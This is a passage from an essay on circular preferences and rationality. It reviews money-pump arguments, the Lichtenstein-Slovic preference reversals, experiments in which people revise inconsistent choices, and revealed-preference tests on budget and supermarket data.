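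Gustafsson also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Mr. S. might answer that his payment was sensible, given how he would have behaved later. Gustafsson agrees, but thinks the preferences are at fault, because their circular structure prevents Mr. S. from simply refusing.

The assumption in Gustafsson's argument that matters most for real people is that preferences are irrational if they would trap a person in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He defends it on the grounds that being rational should not be a matter of luck. He does not claim that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, so someone who has them may never lose money, even if the argument succeeds.

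A real dealer would need to know the person's cycle and be able to supply each option on demand. Inconsistent choices would slow the trade further. If each trial is independent, the student listed first in Tversky's gamble experiment would accept five free swaps in a row around the cycle only about 37 per cent of the time. A dealer could repeat an offer after a refusal, but even a small fee might lead the person to refuse swaps where their preference is weak.

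### Prices that contradict choices

Experimenters found an easier target in people whose prices contradict their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 with probability 0.99 | $1 with probability 0.01 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 with probability 0.33 | $2 with probability 0.67 | $3.94 |

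People first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and put a price on it. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students showed a preference reversal every time they had chosen the safer bet. The rates in all three experiments were as follows:

| Participants | Kind of price | Payoffs | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
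|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | lowest selling price | imaginary | 83% of safer-bet choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 students | highest buying price | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | lowest selling price | real | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain these results. Students in the first experiment who chose the safer bet rated the strength of their preference on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), averaging 3.10 when they reversed and 3.06 when they did not. Random mistakes don't explain the results either. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a share p of true preferences favoured the safer bet in both tasks, and that people sometimes reported the opposite by mistake. To fit the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

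They argue that people setting a price start from the prize and then adjust too little for the odds. One student defended his price for a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give the odds more weight.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in 1973 on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who staked their own money. When the gamblers chose the safer bet, they set a higher price on the long shot about four times in five. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott said they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. But the reversals persisted. When people who received a flat fee chose the safer bet, they set a higher price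 on the long shot 56 per cent of the time. Among people who played for real money, the figure was 70 per cent. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but setting a higher price on the safer bet, stayed below 15 per cent in both groups.

### Cycles or bad prices

Taken at face value, a preference reversal is a circular preference. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. This person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $7, prefers $7 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet. A dealer could sell them the long shot for $7, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4, making $3 each round.

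However, the dealer may not be able to rely on these prices, because a person who would not sell the long shot for less than $7 may be unwilling to buy it for $7. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for selling prices, the prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the expected payout. When they asked for buying prices in the second experiment, the average was about equal to the expected payout.

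In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate circular preferences from bad prices. They also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the two prices. In the example above, the sum could be $5. For someone who has shown this reversal, the two extra choices can come out in four ways:

| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safer bet? | What is wrong | Share of reversals |
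|---|---|---|---|
| long shot | $5 | the choices form a cycle | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | the price of the long shot is too high | 66% |
| long shot | safer bet | the price of the safer bet is too low | 6% |
| $5 | safer bet | both prices are wrong | 18% |

So the person's choices were transitive in nine out of ten reversals. A utility function could represent those choices, but it could not also represent the prices. An economist who estimated the function from prices would rank the two bets in the wrong order.

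These percentages are shares of reversals, not of people, and they depend on the options. Loomes and colleagues didn't ask for prices and still found many more cycles in the direction regret theory predicts than in the other. A later experiment on delayed payments also found substantial intransitivity in choices, along with overpricing. Overpricing the long shot still best explains most reversals in the classic bets.

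### Trading against the participants

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump on participants whose prices and choices conflicted, so that a reversal cost them real money. After a few rounds of losses, the reversals had largely disappeared. Some people revise their answers even without losing money. When Lichtenstein and Slovic simply explained to 11 students that their answers were inconsistent, nine changed at least one.

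Markets may teach people to set consistent prices without removing circular preferences. If most reversals come from overpricing the long shot, participants could stop their losses by lowering that one price, without changing their choices. Repeated auctions have a similar effect. In one experiment with immediate feedback, people's bids generally agreed with their choices by the fifth round. These results concern how people learn to set prices. They don't show what would happen to the student who prefers gamble a to b, b to c, and so on back to a, because that cycle involves no prices.

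The losses also came in quick succession. Someone who slightly overpays for a car radio this year and slightly overpays to get rid of it in five years doesn't learn from the losses in the same way.

### Fred's lunch

Some philosophers think that certain cycles need no cure. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes a man called Fred who sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, and since $2 hardly matters to him, he prefers that. For the same reason he prefers a saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Then he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza. A difference of $4 does matter to him, and he goes back to the pizza. Baumann gives these illustrative values:

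| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred's preferences follow the same pattern as the car buyer's, but Baumann denies that they involve any mistake. Fred notices the $2 and knows exactly what he is paying. He has two criteria, and on one of them, a difference twice as large matters much more than twice as much. Baumann thinks most important decisions are like this. He would require transitivity only when a single criterion matters, or when every difference counts in proportion to its size. In his view, someone who prefers bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas purely for their taste would still be irrational.

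Davidson and colleagues argued that a cycle makes rational choice impossible, because whatever Mr. S. takes, he prefers something else. Baumann accepts that Fred has no best option, but denies that he is stuck. In Baumann's view, rationality requires Fred to pick one of the meals and eat it, but doesn't require him to pick any particular one.

One of Baumann's replies to the money pump is that Fred would stop trading once he saw what was happening. The upfront pump answers this, because in it Fred pays because he sees what is coming. Baumann also objects that the argument assumes Fred could have had transitive preferences, which is the point in dispute, but transitivity is not among Gustafsson's premises. Baumann's fallback reply is stronger. It holds that if Fred has good reasons for each preference, being open to exploitation is a misfortune rather than a fault. Gustafsson directly denies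 this by claiming that rationality can't depend on luck, and neither side can prove its principle to the other.

Baumann also appeals to indifference. Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, so they are indifferent between neighbouring cups in a series where each has one more grain than the last, yet they dislike a cup with 10,000 grains. Many philosophers accept this failure of transitivity, although a dealer could exploit it too. Davidson and colleagues had already replied that a rational person need not be able to detect a difference between any two neighbouring cups, but has to accept that at least two neighbours differ in value if the last cup is worse than the first.

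I think many economists would say that the best answer to Baumann starts from the money column in the table. Fred pays the same $4 whether he moves from pizza to saltimbocca in one step or two. Let v(x) be the value to him of having x dollars left, and suppose he has $20. The two small steps cost him v(18) − v(16) and v(16) − v(14), which add up to v(18) − v(14), the cost of the large step. This holds for any curve v. But in Baumann's numbers, the small steps cost 0.002 in total and the large one costs 0.799, so the cost Fred sees in the large step cannot be what the money is worth to him.

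Baumann would reply that an option is desirable only in comparison with another. That may be true of the prestige of an academic post, but it is hard to believe about Fred's $4, because what he can buy with it next week does not depend on which meals he compared today.

A further difficulty, which Baumann acknowledges, involves no series of trades. Suppose a die decides what Fred eats:

| Ticket | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
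|---|---|---|---|
| First | saltimbocca | spaghetti | pizza |
| Second | spaghetti | pizza | saltimbocca |

Whatever the die shows, Fred prefers the meal on the first ticket. He should therefore be willing to pay a little to exchange the second ticket for the first, although both give him the same chance of each meal. This reasoning uses the rule that one should prefer an option that is better in every case. Baumann concludes that the rule needs to be modified when preferences are circular. That is a serious drawback of accepting Fred's cycle, since the rule is at least as plausible as transitivity.

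### Splitting the options

Donald Davidson later compared preference with length, in a passage that Veit quotes. If "longer than" seemed intransitive, we would try hard to reinterpret our measurements before giving up the idea of length, and Davidson thought we should treat "preferred to" the same way. We can always reinterpret preferences by describing the options more finely. Davidson and colleagues used this method for changing preferences. If Mr. S. values a post differently in March than in January, they count the post in January and the post in March as two alternatives, and the cycle disappears.

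The same method removes Fred's cycle if we say that he prefers "spaghetti when the alternative is pizza" to "pizza when the alternative is spaghetti", and so on. This turns three options into six, each of which appears in only one comparison. Assigning 1 to each option he chooses and 0 to each he rejects gives a utility function, but, like the forum proposal described earlier, this works for any choices he might make.

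As Baumann points out, the finer description rules out transitive preferences along with circular ones, because no option appears in two comparisons. The resulting function also predicts nothing. If Fred has to choose from a menu with all three meals, "pizza when the alternatives are spaghetti and saltimbocca" is a new option, and none of the six numbers applies to it. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar problem with treating every choice as the result of a momentary ranking, since no evidence could then reveal how a person ranks more than two things. They thought it better to treat preferences as dispositions that last for some time, and choices as evidence for them.

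Sometimes, though, the finer description is plainly right. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. For him, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is different from staying at home after turning down Rome.

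Under Broome's rule, we may count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them. The mere availability of another option doesn't justify a preference, but cowardice can, so Maurice may have a utility function after all. Gustafsson uses a similar rule so that transitivity again rules out some preferences. Maurice cares about not being a coward, so the option to consider is "home, without cowardice". If he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice, his preferences are circular, and relabelling the options doesn't change that.

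The rule also affects how regret is treated. If it hurts to win £5 when the other bet would have paid £10, then £5 with regret and £5 without it are different outcomes, and some of the cycles that regret theory predicts disappear. A person who pays in the upfront pump might similarly argue that keeping a post is worse after paying for it needlessly. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about that difference beyond the money itself.

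Under this rule, an observer who has only a list of Maurice's choices cannot tell whether they are circular. The observer also has to know his reasons and judge whether they are good ones, which economists hoped to avoid when they replaced pleasure with preference. Someone who wants only to predict choices can use a more modest test. If Maurice avoids looking cowardly in other situations too, adding cowardice to the description of his options helps to predict what he will do next. A distinction that explains only the choice that prompted it has no use except to preserve the claim that he has a utility function.

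## What people do when their inconsistencies are pointed out

The argument over Fred's lunch leaves out Fred's own opinion. If a friend told him that his three preferences run in a circle, Fred might change one of them, or he might see nothing wrong. If people readily give up their cycles, the cycles look more like mistakes than like something they want. Experimenters have therefore shown people their own inconsistent choices and let them revise those choices.

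How people respond depends partly on which axiom they have broken. This matters because a utility function can still rank the options for someone who rejects independence, but not for someone who keeps circular preferences.

### Interviews and arguments

Tversky interviewed the students after his gamble experiment. The student whose choices departed furthest from transitivity on Tversky's test accurately described his method as taking the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his choices circular, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they said they had paid no special attention to it but were almost certain that their preferences obeyed it. After the experiment on choosing between college applicants, some students denied having made circular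 choices and asked to see the record. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

These students plainly thought their preferences should be transitive, but we can't tell from their remarks which choices they would have given up.

In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives the chance to revise their choices. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), the executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, and discussed the rules with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. Most of their choices obeyed the rules either from the start or after the discussion. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites the study as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. Later researchers worried that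 MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got a different result in 1974, but they were testing the independence axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of rational choice on a version of this axiom, broke it himself when he considered Allais's gambles, then reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people the arguments for and against the axiom, and few of those who had broken it changed their choices. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, but most of them still chose as the axiom requires in Allais's problem.

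### Ranking retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. The students chose between plans that would determine how much they could spend each year from the age of 65. In one version, three of the five plans were these:

| Plan | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| X | $225,000 (25% chance), $108,000 (50%) or $52,000 (25%) |
| Y | $150,000 (50%), $108,000 (25%) or $52,000 (25%) |
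| Z | $225,000 (25%), $108,000 (25%) or $72,000 (50%) |

A student might choose plan X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The students compared every pair of plans in three formats, such as a tree of successive investments or a simple list of outcomes, so each student could make circular choices in up to three formats. When a student's choices were circular, the experimenters displayed the plans involved on a screen, explained that they could not work out a ranking from the choices, and invited the student to supply one. The student could also tick a box labeled "I do not want to rank these options!"

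Of the students in the later of two groups, 237 came back two to four weeks afterwards and went through the procedure again, usually with different sums of money. On average, they made circular choices in this many of the three formats:

| | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second visit | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Between the start of the first visit and the end of the second, cycles fell from 38.1 per cent of the possible number to 5.3 per cent. When these students saw the screen, they ranked the plans 73 per cent of the time. They said they liked the plans equally in only 15 per cent of the 160 refusals. In 46 per cent they said they didn't know which plan they preferred, and in 14 per cent they said ranking the plans was too hard.

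The fall to 5.3 per cent shows that students were willing to rank the plans, but not that they had a ranking all along. Once a student had typed in a ranking, the computer changed the earlier choices to match, so even a student who typed the numbers at random would have ended up with no circular choices. The figures from the start of the second visit are more informative, because nobody had yet prompted the students to revise their choices at that visit. They had been through the whole procedure a few weeks earlier, and they still made circular choices about three quarters as often as the first time.

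Before making any choices, students read about a game-show winner with circular preferences, who preferred the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. On the first visit, 54 per cent of those who later returned said they could imagine feeling that way. Their answers barely predicted how many cycles appeared in their own choices (correlation 0.07).

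### Choosing a rule before making choices

When an experimenter points out a cycle in people's choices, people may take it as criticism and change their answers to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. If people had endorsed transitivity, the experimenters could show them that their choices conflicted with a rule they had chosen themselves.

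The experiment had three parts. In the first, 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and then preferred lottery A to B and B to C, the computer would give them A over C without asking. Accepting a rule therefore meant giving up some control, and the decision could affect their pay. In the second part, participants made 33 choices between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. In the third, they saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

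Eighty-three per cent of the participants accepted transitivity, and 43 per cent of those who did later broke it at least once. The percentages below show how people settled the conflicts for five of the six rules. They do not add up to 100 because some people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
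|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: make the same choice when the same options return | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of exceeding any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People who broke transitivity were about 13 times as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, though this is based on only 41 conflicts. People who broke independence left the conflict unresolved more often than they changed their choices to fit the rule.

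Leaving a conflict alone is weak evidence that a person wants it. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90 per cent, yet people kept half of their violations of it. It is hard to believe that they did so deliberately when they wanted as much money as possible. Many may not have understood the explanation, since the rules for dominance and independence both involve mixing lotteries. Others may have been tired. People left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time they had a chance to revise under a given rule and 40 per cent the last time, although a gap this size could be due to chance.

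Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of lotteries that tested transitivity, one lottery was clearly the best, with a higher average payout and less to lose. Someone who makes circular choices among such lotteries was probably not paying attention and will correct the mistake. The 66 per cent figure for transitivity is therefore weak evidence about the student who preferred gamble a to b, b to c and so on, because his cycle followed from a method he could explain.

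### Would people accept any rule?

Participants who see a neat diagram labelled as a rule may assume that sensible people follow it. To measure this tendency, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in "control axioms", each of which reverses one of the ordinary rules. Under the control for transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A, which makes a cycle. Only 11 per cent of participants accepted this rule, and their choices conflicted with it in 22 cases. They dropped the rule in half of those cases and never kept it and changed their choices to fit.

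So people in the laboratory did not simply obey, but the online results were less clear. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence on 500 people over the internet, 75 per cent accepted the rule and 25 per cent accepted its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule they had accepted in 31 per cent of conflicts, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 against 17 per cent), while those who scored above average did the two about equally often. If people revised their choices because they understood the reason for independence, one would expect the better reasoners to favour it more.

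Benjamin and colleagues add that a reversed rule does little to balance the original, because nobody has a reason to want it. Participants see a simple, attractive rule beside an absurd one, with no explanation of why a thoughtful person might make an exception to the attractive rule. Participants in the 1974 study did read such reasons, and many found them convincing.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by not mentioning rules. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. A measure of agreement with expected utility theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect agreement. Benjamin and colleagues regard results like these as a lower limit on how far people would move if they understood the axioms. The true effect of understanding is probably between this modest shift and the near disappearance of cycles among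 their own students.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one rule at a time, comparing people who had accepted a rule and broken it with people who had accepted and broken its opposite. For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, the first group was more likely to bring their choices into line. The researchers found no reliable difference for the other four rules, and conclude there is no evidence that people regard those violations as mistakes.

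For some of the four rules, there was too little data to show much. People changed their choices in 79 per cent of the conflicts with consistency, as often as for any rule in the experiment. But so few people had accepted the opposite of consistency that there were only seven conflicts with it for comparison. The conclusion about independence is firmer, because the larger online experiment also supports it.

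Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment online with 451 people. They tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives, because too few people accept the opposite of transitivity to allow a comparison. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, against 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms the direction of the original result, but most violations remained. Participants were also less discerning than those in the laboratory about which rules they accepted. Seventy-eight per cent accepted the genuine rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both, although the two contradict each other.

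### People who keep their cycles

In papers from 2024 and 2025, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the 1974 study with much larger samples and again found that people who violate independence mostly continue to do so after reading Savage's argument for it. They also object that Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. This excluded anyone who rejected transitivity from the start and then made circular choices, although these people are the most likely to have chosen that way deliberately.

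Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to include them. They left out the reversed rules and called each remaining rule a "choice assistant". At the end, participants reviewed all their choices under each rule together, whether or not they had accepted the rule or broken it. To test transitivity, the researchers adapted two sets of lotteries from the regret experiment by Loomes and colleagues. One set offered a long shot (€24 with probability 0.4, otherwise €5), a safer bet (€14 with probability 0.7, otherwise €3) and a sure €9. No option is obviously best, and someone who wants to avoid regret has a reason to choose in a circle.

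A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule of transitivity and obeying it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 237 participants in the main experiment, 28 per cent broke transitivity at least once, and 41 of them could be classified this way. Eleven had made a mistake. The other 30, about one in eight of all participants, had broken the rule intentionally, leaving at least one cycle in place after looking at one of their own.

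The result depends heavily on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted transitivity at the outset, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell from 73 per cent to a little under half. Most of those who kept a cycle intentionally had therefore not accepted transitivity in the first place.

But people were choosing between a rule and their own judgment, so some may have turned down the rule because they like to decide for themselves, not because they wanted a cycle. Inertia also inflates the count of intentional violations, because someone who had declined the rule, slipped once, and then clicked through the review without changing anything would count as having broken transitivity intentionally. Across the four rules in the experiment, people left their decision about the rule unchanged in 90 per cent of cases. Herweg and colleagues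 reply that the people they classified as intentional were not just clicking through, since 29 per cent of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the rule, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. This supports their classification of the violations that involved a change of mind, but the other 71 per cent remain open to doubt.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied people who had said they wanted to be transitive, mostly using lotteries where a cycle was likely to be a mistake. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries where people could have a reason to choose in a cycle, and included people who had not said they wanted to be transitive. It seems that most people who endorse transitivity will correct an obvious mistake, and that a minority will keep a cycle they have a reason for. Neither experiment shows how large that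 minority is outside the laboratory.

### Uncovering a ranking or making one

Suppose the woman looking for a flat, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, agrees that this won't do. She can remove the cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Ranking she ends up with |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Transitivity requires her to change at least one of her preferences, but it doesn't determine which. Reversing any one of the three would be an equally small change, and each reversal would put a different flat first. Two people with the same cycle could therefore both remove the inconsistency and choose different flats.

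Sometimes there is a correct way to resolve an inconsistency. If someone comparing flats misread the rent of one, she should revisit the comparisons that the mistake affected. The economist Charles Plott proposed a more general idea, the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have consistent preferences but learn what they are only through thought and experience. On this view, revising choices helps people see preferences they already had. Benjamin and colleagues similarly assume that reconsidered choices come closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, and that an adviser should give those choices more weight.

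Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who "purify" preferences, by trying to remove the distortions caused by faulty psychology, imagine a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person. But nobody has explained what mental process would give this inner agent consistent preferences. Good reasoning can correct a false belief or a slip in arithmetic, but a person who reasoned perfectly might still want different things in different settings.

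The example of the flats supports this objection. The woman may know every fact about all three and count correctly, yet have no view on how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth. More careful thought might lead her to form one, but if she forms it because someone asked, her ranking of the flats is new.

If revision uncovers a ranking that was already there, people who revise on two separate occasions should arrive at the same one. Among the students who returned for a second visit in Benjamin and colleagues' study, choices on the two visits agreed 68.1 per cent of the time before any revision and 72.2 per cent after it. For students who saw the same sums of money on both visits, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 per cent. The rise is small but too large to be due to chance, so the revisions were not arbitrary. Even with identical sums, though, more than a fifth of the revised choices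 differed a few weeks later, which is more than one would expect if the students were following a fixed ranking. Their tastes might have changed in the meantime, but a few weeks is a short time for a student's view of retirement to shift.

The students' explanations are just as mixed, though they concern choices that differed between formats, not cycles. When students changed such a choice, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 per cent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues read the second answer as a sign that the students had come to understand their preferences better. But if the answer is taken literally, the experiment changed the preferences it was meant to reveal.

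The same question came up in an online forum discussion about whether an AI could work out what a person wants. One participant denied that people have utility functions but suggested that, when someone's preferences are circular, the AI should rely on how that person would choose to resolve the cycle. Another asked what resolving a cycle could mean "if there are no transitive preferences underneath". The second participant thought such preferences do exist, and compared a person to a chess program that uses quick rules of thumb for some moves and a deep search for others. Not all of the program's moves are good, but its single goal is to win.

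The comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. The rules of chess define checkmate, so we can identify the program's errors independently of the program. We have no such standard for identifying which of the woman's three preferences is the error.

People can resolve a cycle in their preferences by making a new decision rather than by discovering a ranking they already held. The resulting ranking may still deserve respect, because they made it knowing about the conflict, and an adviser could reasonably follow it. But it would be a mistake to use it as evidence of what they wanted before, or to assume that they would resolve the conflict the same way next year.

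### Advising someone who will not revise

Some people decline to rank the options, and others defend their cycles. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to advise such people without guessing at hidden preferences. Under their proposal, an adviser should rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is also available. If the person's choices conflict, the adviser leaves the two unranked.

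Suppose the woman makes these choices among the flats:

| Flats on offer | She picks |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She never picks B when A is on offer, or C when B is on offer, so A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Her choices between A and C conflict, because she picks C when only those two are available and A when all three are. The adviser can tell her not to take B if she could have A, and not to take C if she could have B, but can't tell her whether to choose A or C.

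A ranking of this kind can have gaps but not cycles. If she ranked flat A above B, B above C and C above A, she would have to refuse all three when they were offered together, because each would be ruled out by another. The proof therefore requires that she does choose one when offered all three. Her choices between pairs, taken alone, could form a cycle without any contradiction.

Because of this caution, the ranking may contain very little information. It has gaps, so it does not give her a utility function. It also depends on the circumstances in which she chooses. In the earlier version of her story, she viewed the flats one after another and could end up choosing any of the three, depending on the order. If the adviser counts all those choices, each of her preferences is contradicted at least once, and no flat ranks above any other.

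A single stray answer can also prevent a strict adviser from ranking two options. Each of Tversky's eight students answered ten questions about pairs of gambles 20 times. Of the 80 combinations of student and question, only two produced the same answer every time, so a strict adviser could rank almost nothing. Bernheim and Rangel allow the adviser to set aside choices that a person made by mistake, for instance by misreading the options. This lets the adviser rank some more of the options, but the adviser then needs a way to recognise mistakes without already assuming a ranking.

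## How closely budget choices and shop records fit a utility function

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose between two options at a time, so each answer gave one comparison. A purchase gives many more, because someone who spends $20 on fruit has passed over every other basket the same $20 would have bought. Economists use these comparisons to test whether a utility function fits a record of ordinary spending.

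### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose a woman spends $20 a week on apples and pears.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 8 pears | $19 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 7 apples, 6 pears | $16 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket plus another apple. If more fruit is better, she must have preferred the first basket to the second. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $4 left, so she must have preferred the second to the first. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can represent both choices.

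Economists call a chosen basket "revealed preferred" to any basket that would have cost the same or less at the time, and "strictly revealed preferred" if the other basket would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting basket and includes a strict comparison. A loop with no strict comparison is allowed, since a person may like several baskets equally.

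The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly the right one. In the form given by Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, a finite record satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one affordable. (Without "increasing" the theorem would be empty, because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases.) An equivalent condition is that one can give each basket i a utility Uᵢ, and each week j a positive number λⱼ, roughly the value of an extra dollar that week, so that

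Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i in week j − amount spent in week j).

For the two baskets of fruit, this requires U₁ ≤ U₂ − 4λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −4λ₂ − λ₁, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Few long records are free of contradictions, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. Afriat's efficiency index treats a basket as a real alternative only if it would have cost no more than a share e of what the person spent. The index is the highest e below which all contradictions disappear. In the example, the second basket stops counting as an alternative in week 1 once e falls below 0.95, because the cut-off is then under $19. The week 2 comparison remains until e falls below 0.80, but a contradiction needs both comparisons, so the index is 0.95. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) would read this as a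 shopper wasting up to 5 per cent of her budget.

The worst contradiction sets the score for the whole record, so a shopper with one severe contradiction scores lower than a shopper with dozens of mild ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a score of 1 does not guarantee a pass. If the second basket had cost exactly $20 in week 1, the contradiction would remain, but the slightest cut in e would remove it, so the score would be 1.

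### Dutch adults and two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round. One round might offer up to 100 points in the first account, up to 50 in the second, or any mixture on the straight line between those two options.

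The index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. An earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley found an average of 0.954, even though those participants made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes about 3 points lower than people on high incomes.

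Someone can score high and still choose badly. A person who puts every point in the first account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect 1, but often buys the more expensive of two equally good chances. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a copy with the two accounts swapped, since a sensible person should not care which account is which. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Many people's choices therefore fit some utility function more closely than they fit one that an adviser would want to follow.

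Choi and colleagues think the index measures a general ability to make decisions. They found that households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income and education. If the ability is general, someone who chooses consistently in an experiment should also do so in a shop.

### The same people in a supermarket

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this directly. They had 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China make 22 choices between two accounts, much as the Dutch participants had. They also used the chain's purchase records to calculate the index from the same customers' spending on meat and vegetables over 24 months.

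| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| No contradictions at all | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Choices more consistent than shuffled ones | 77% | 23% |

Average consistency scores in the experiment and the shop were almost equal, but individual customers' scores were uncorrelated, so a customer's consistency in the experiment did not help predict their consistency in the shop.

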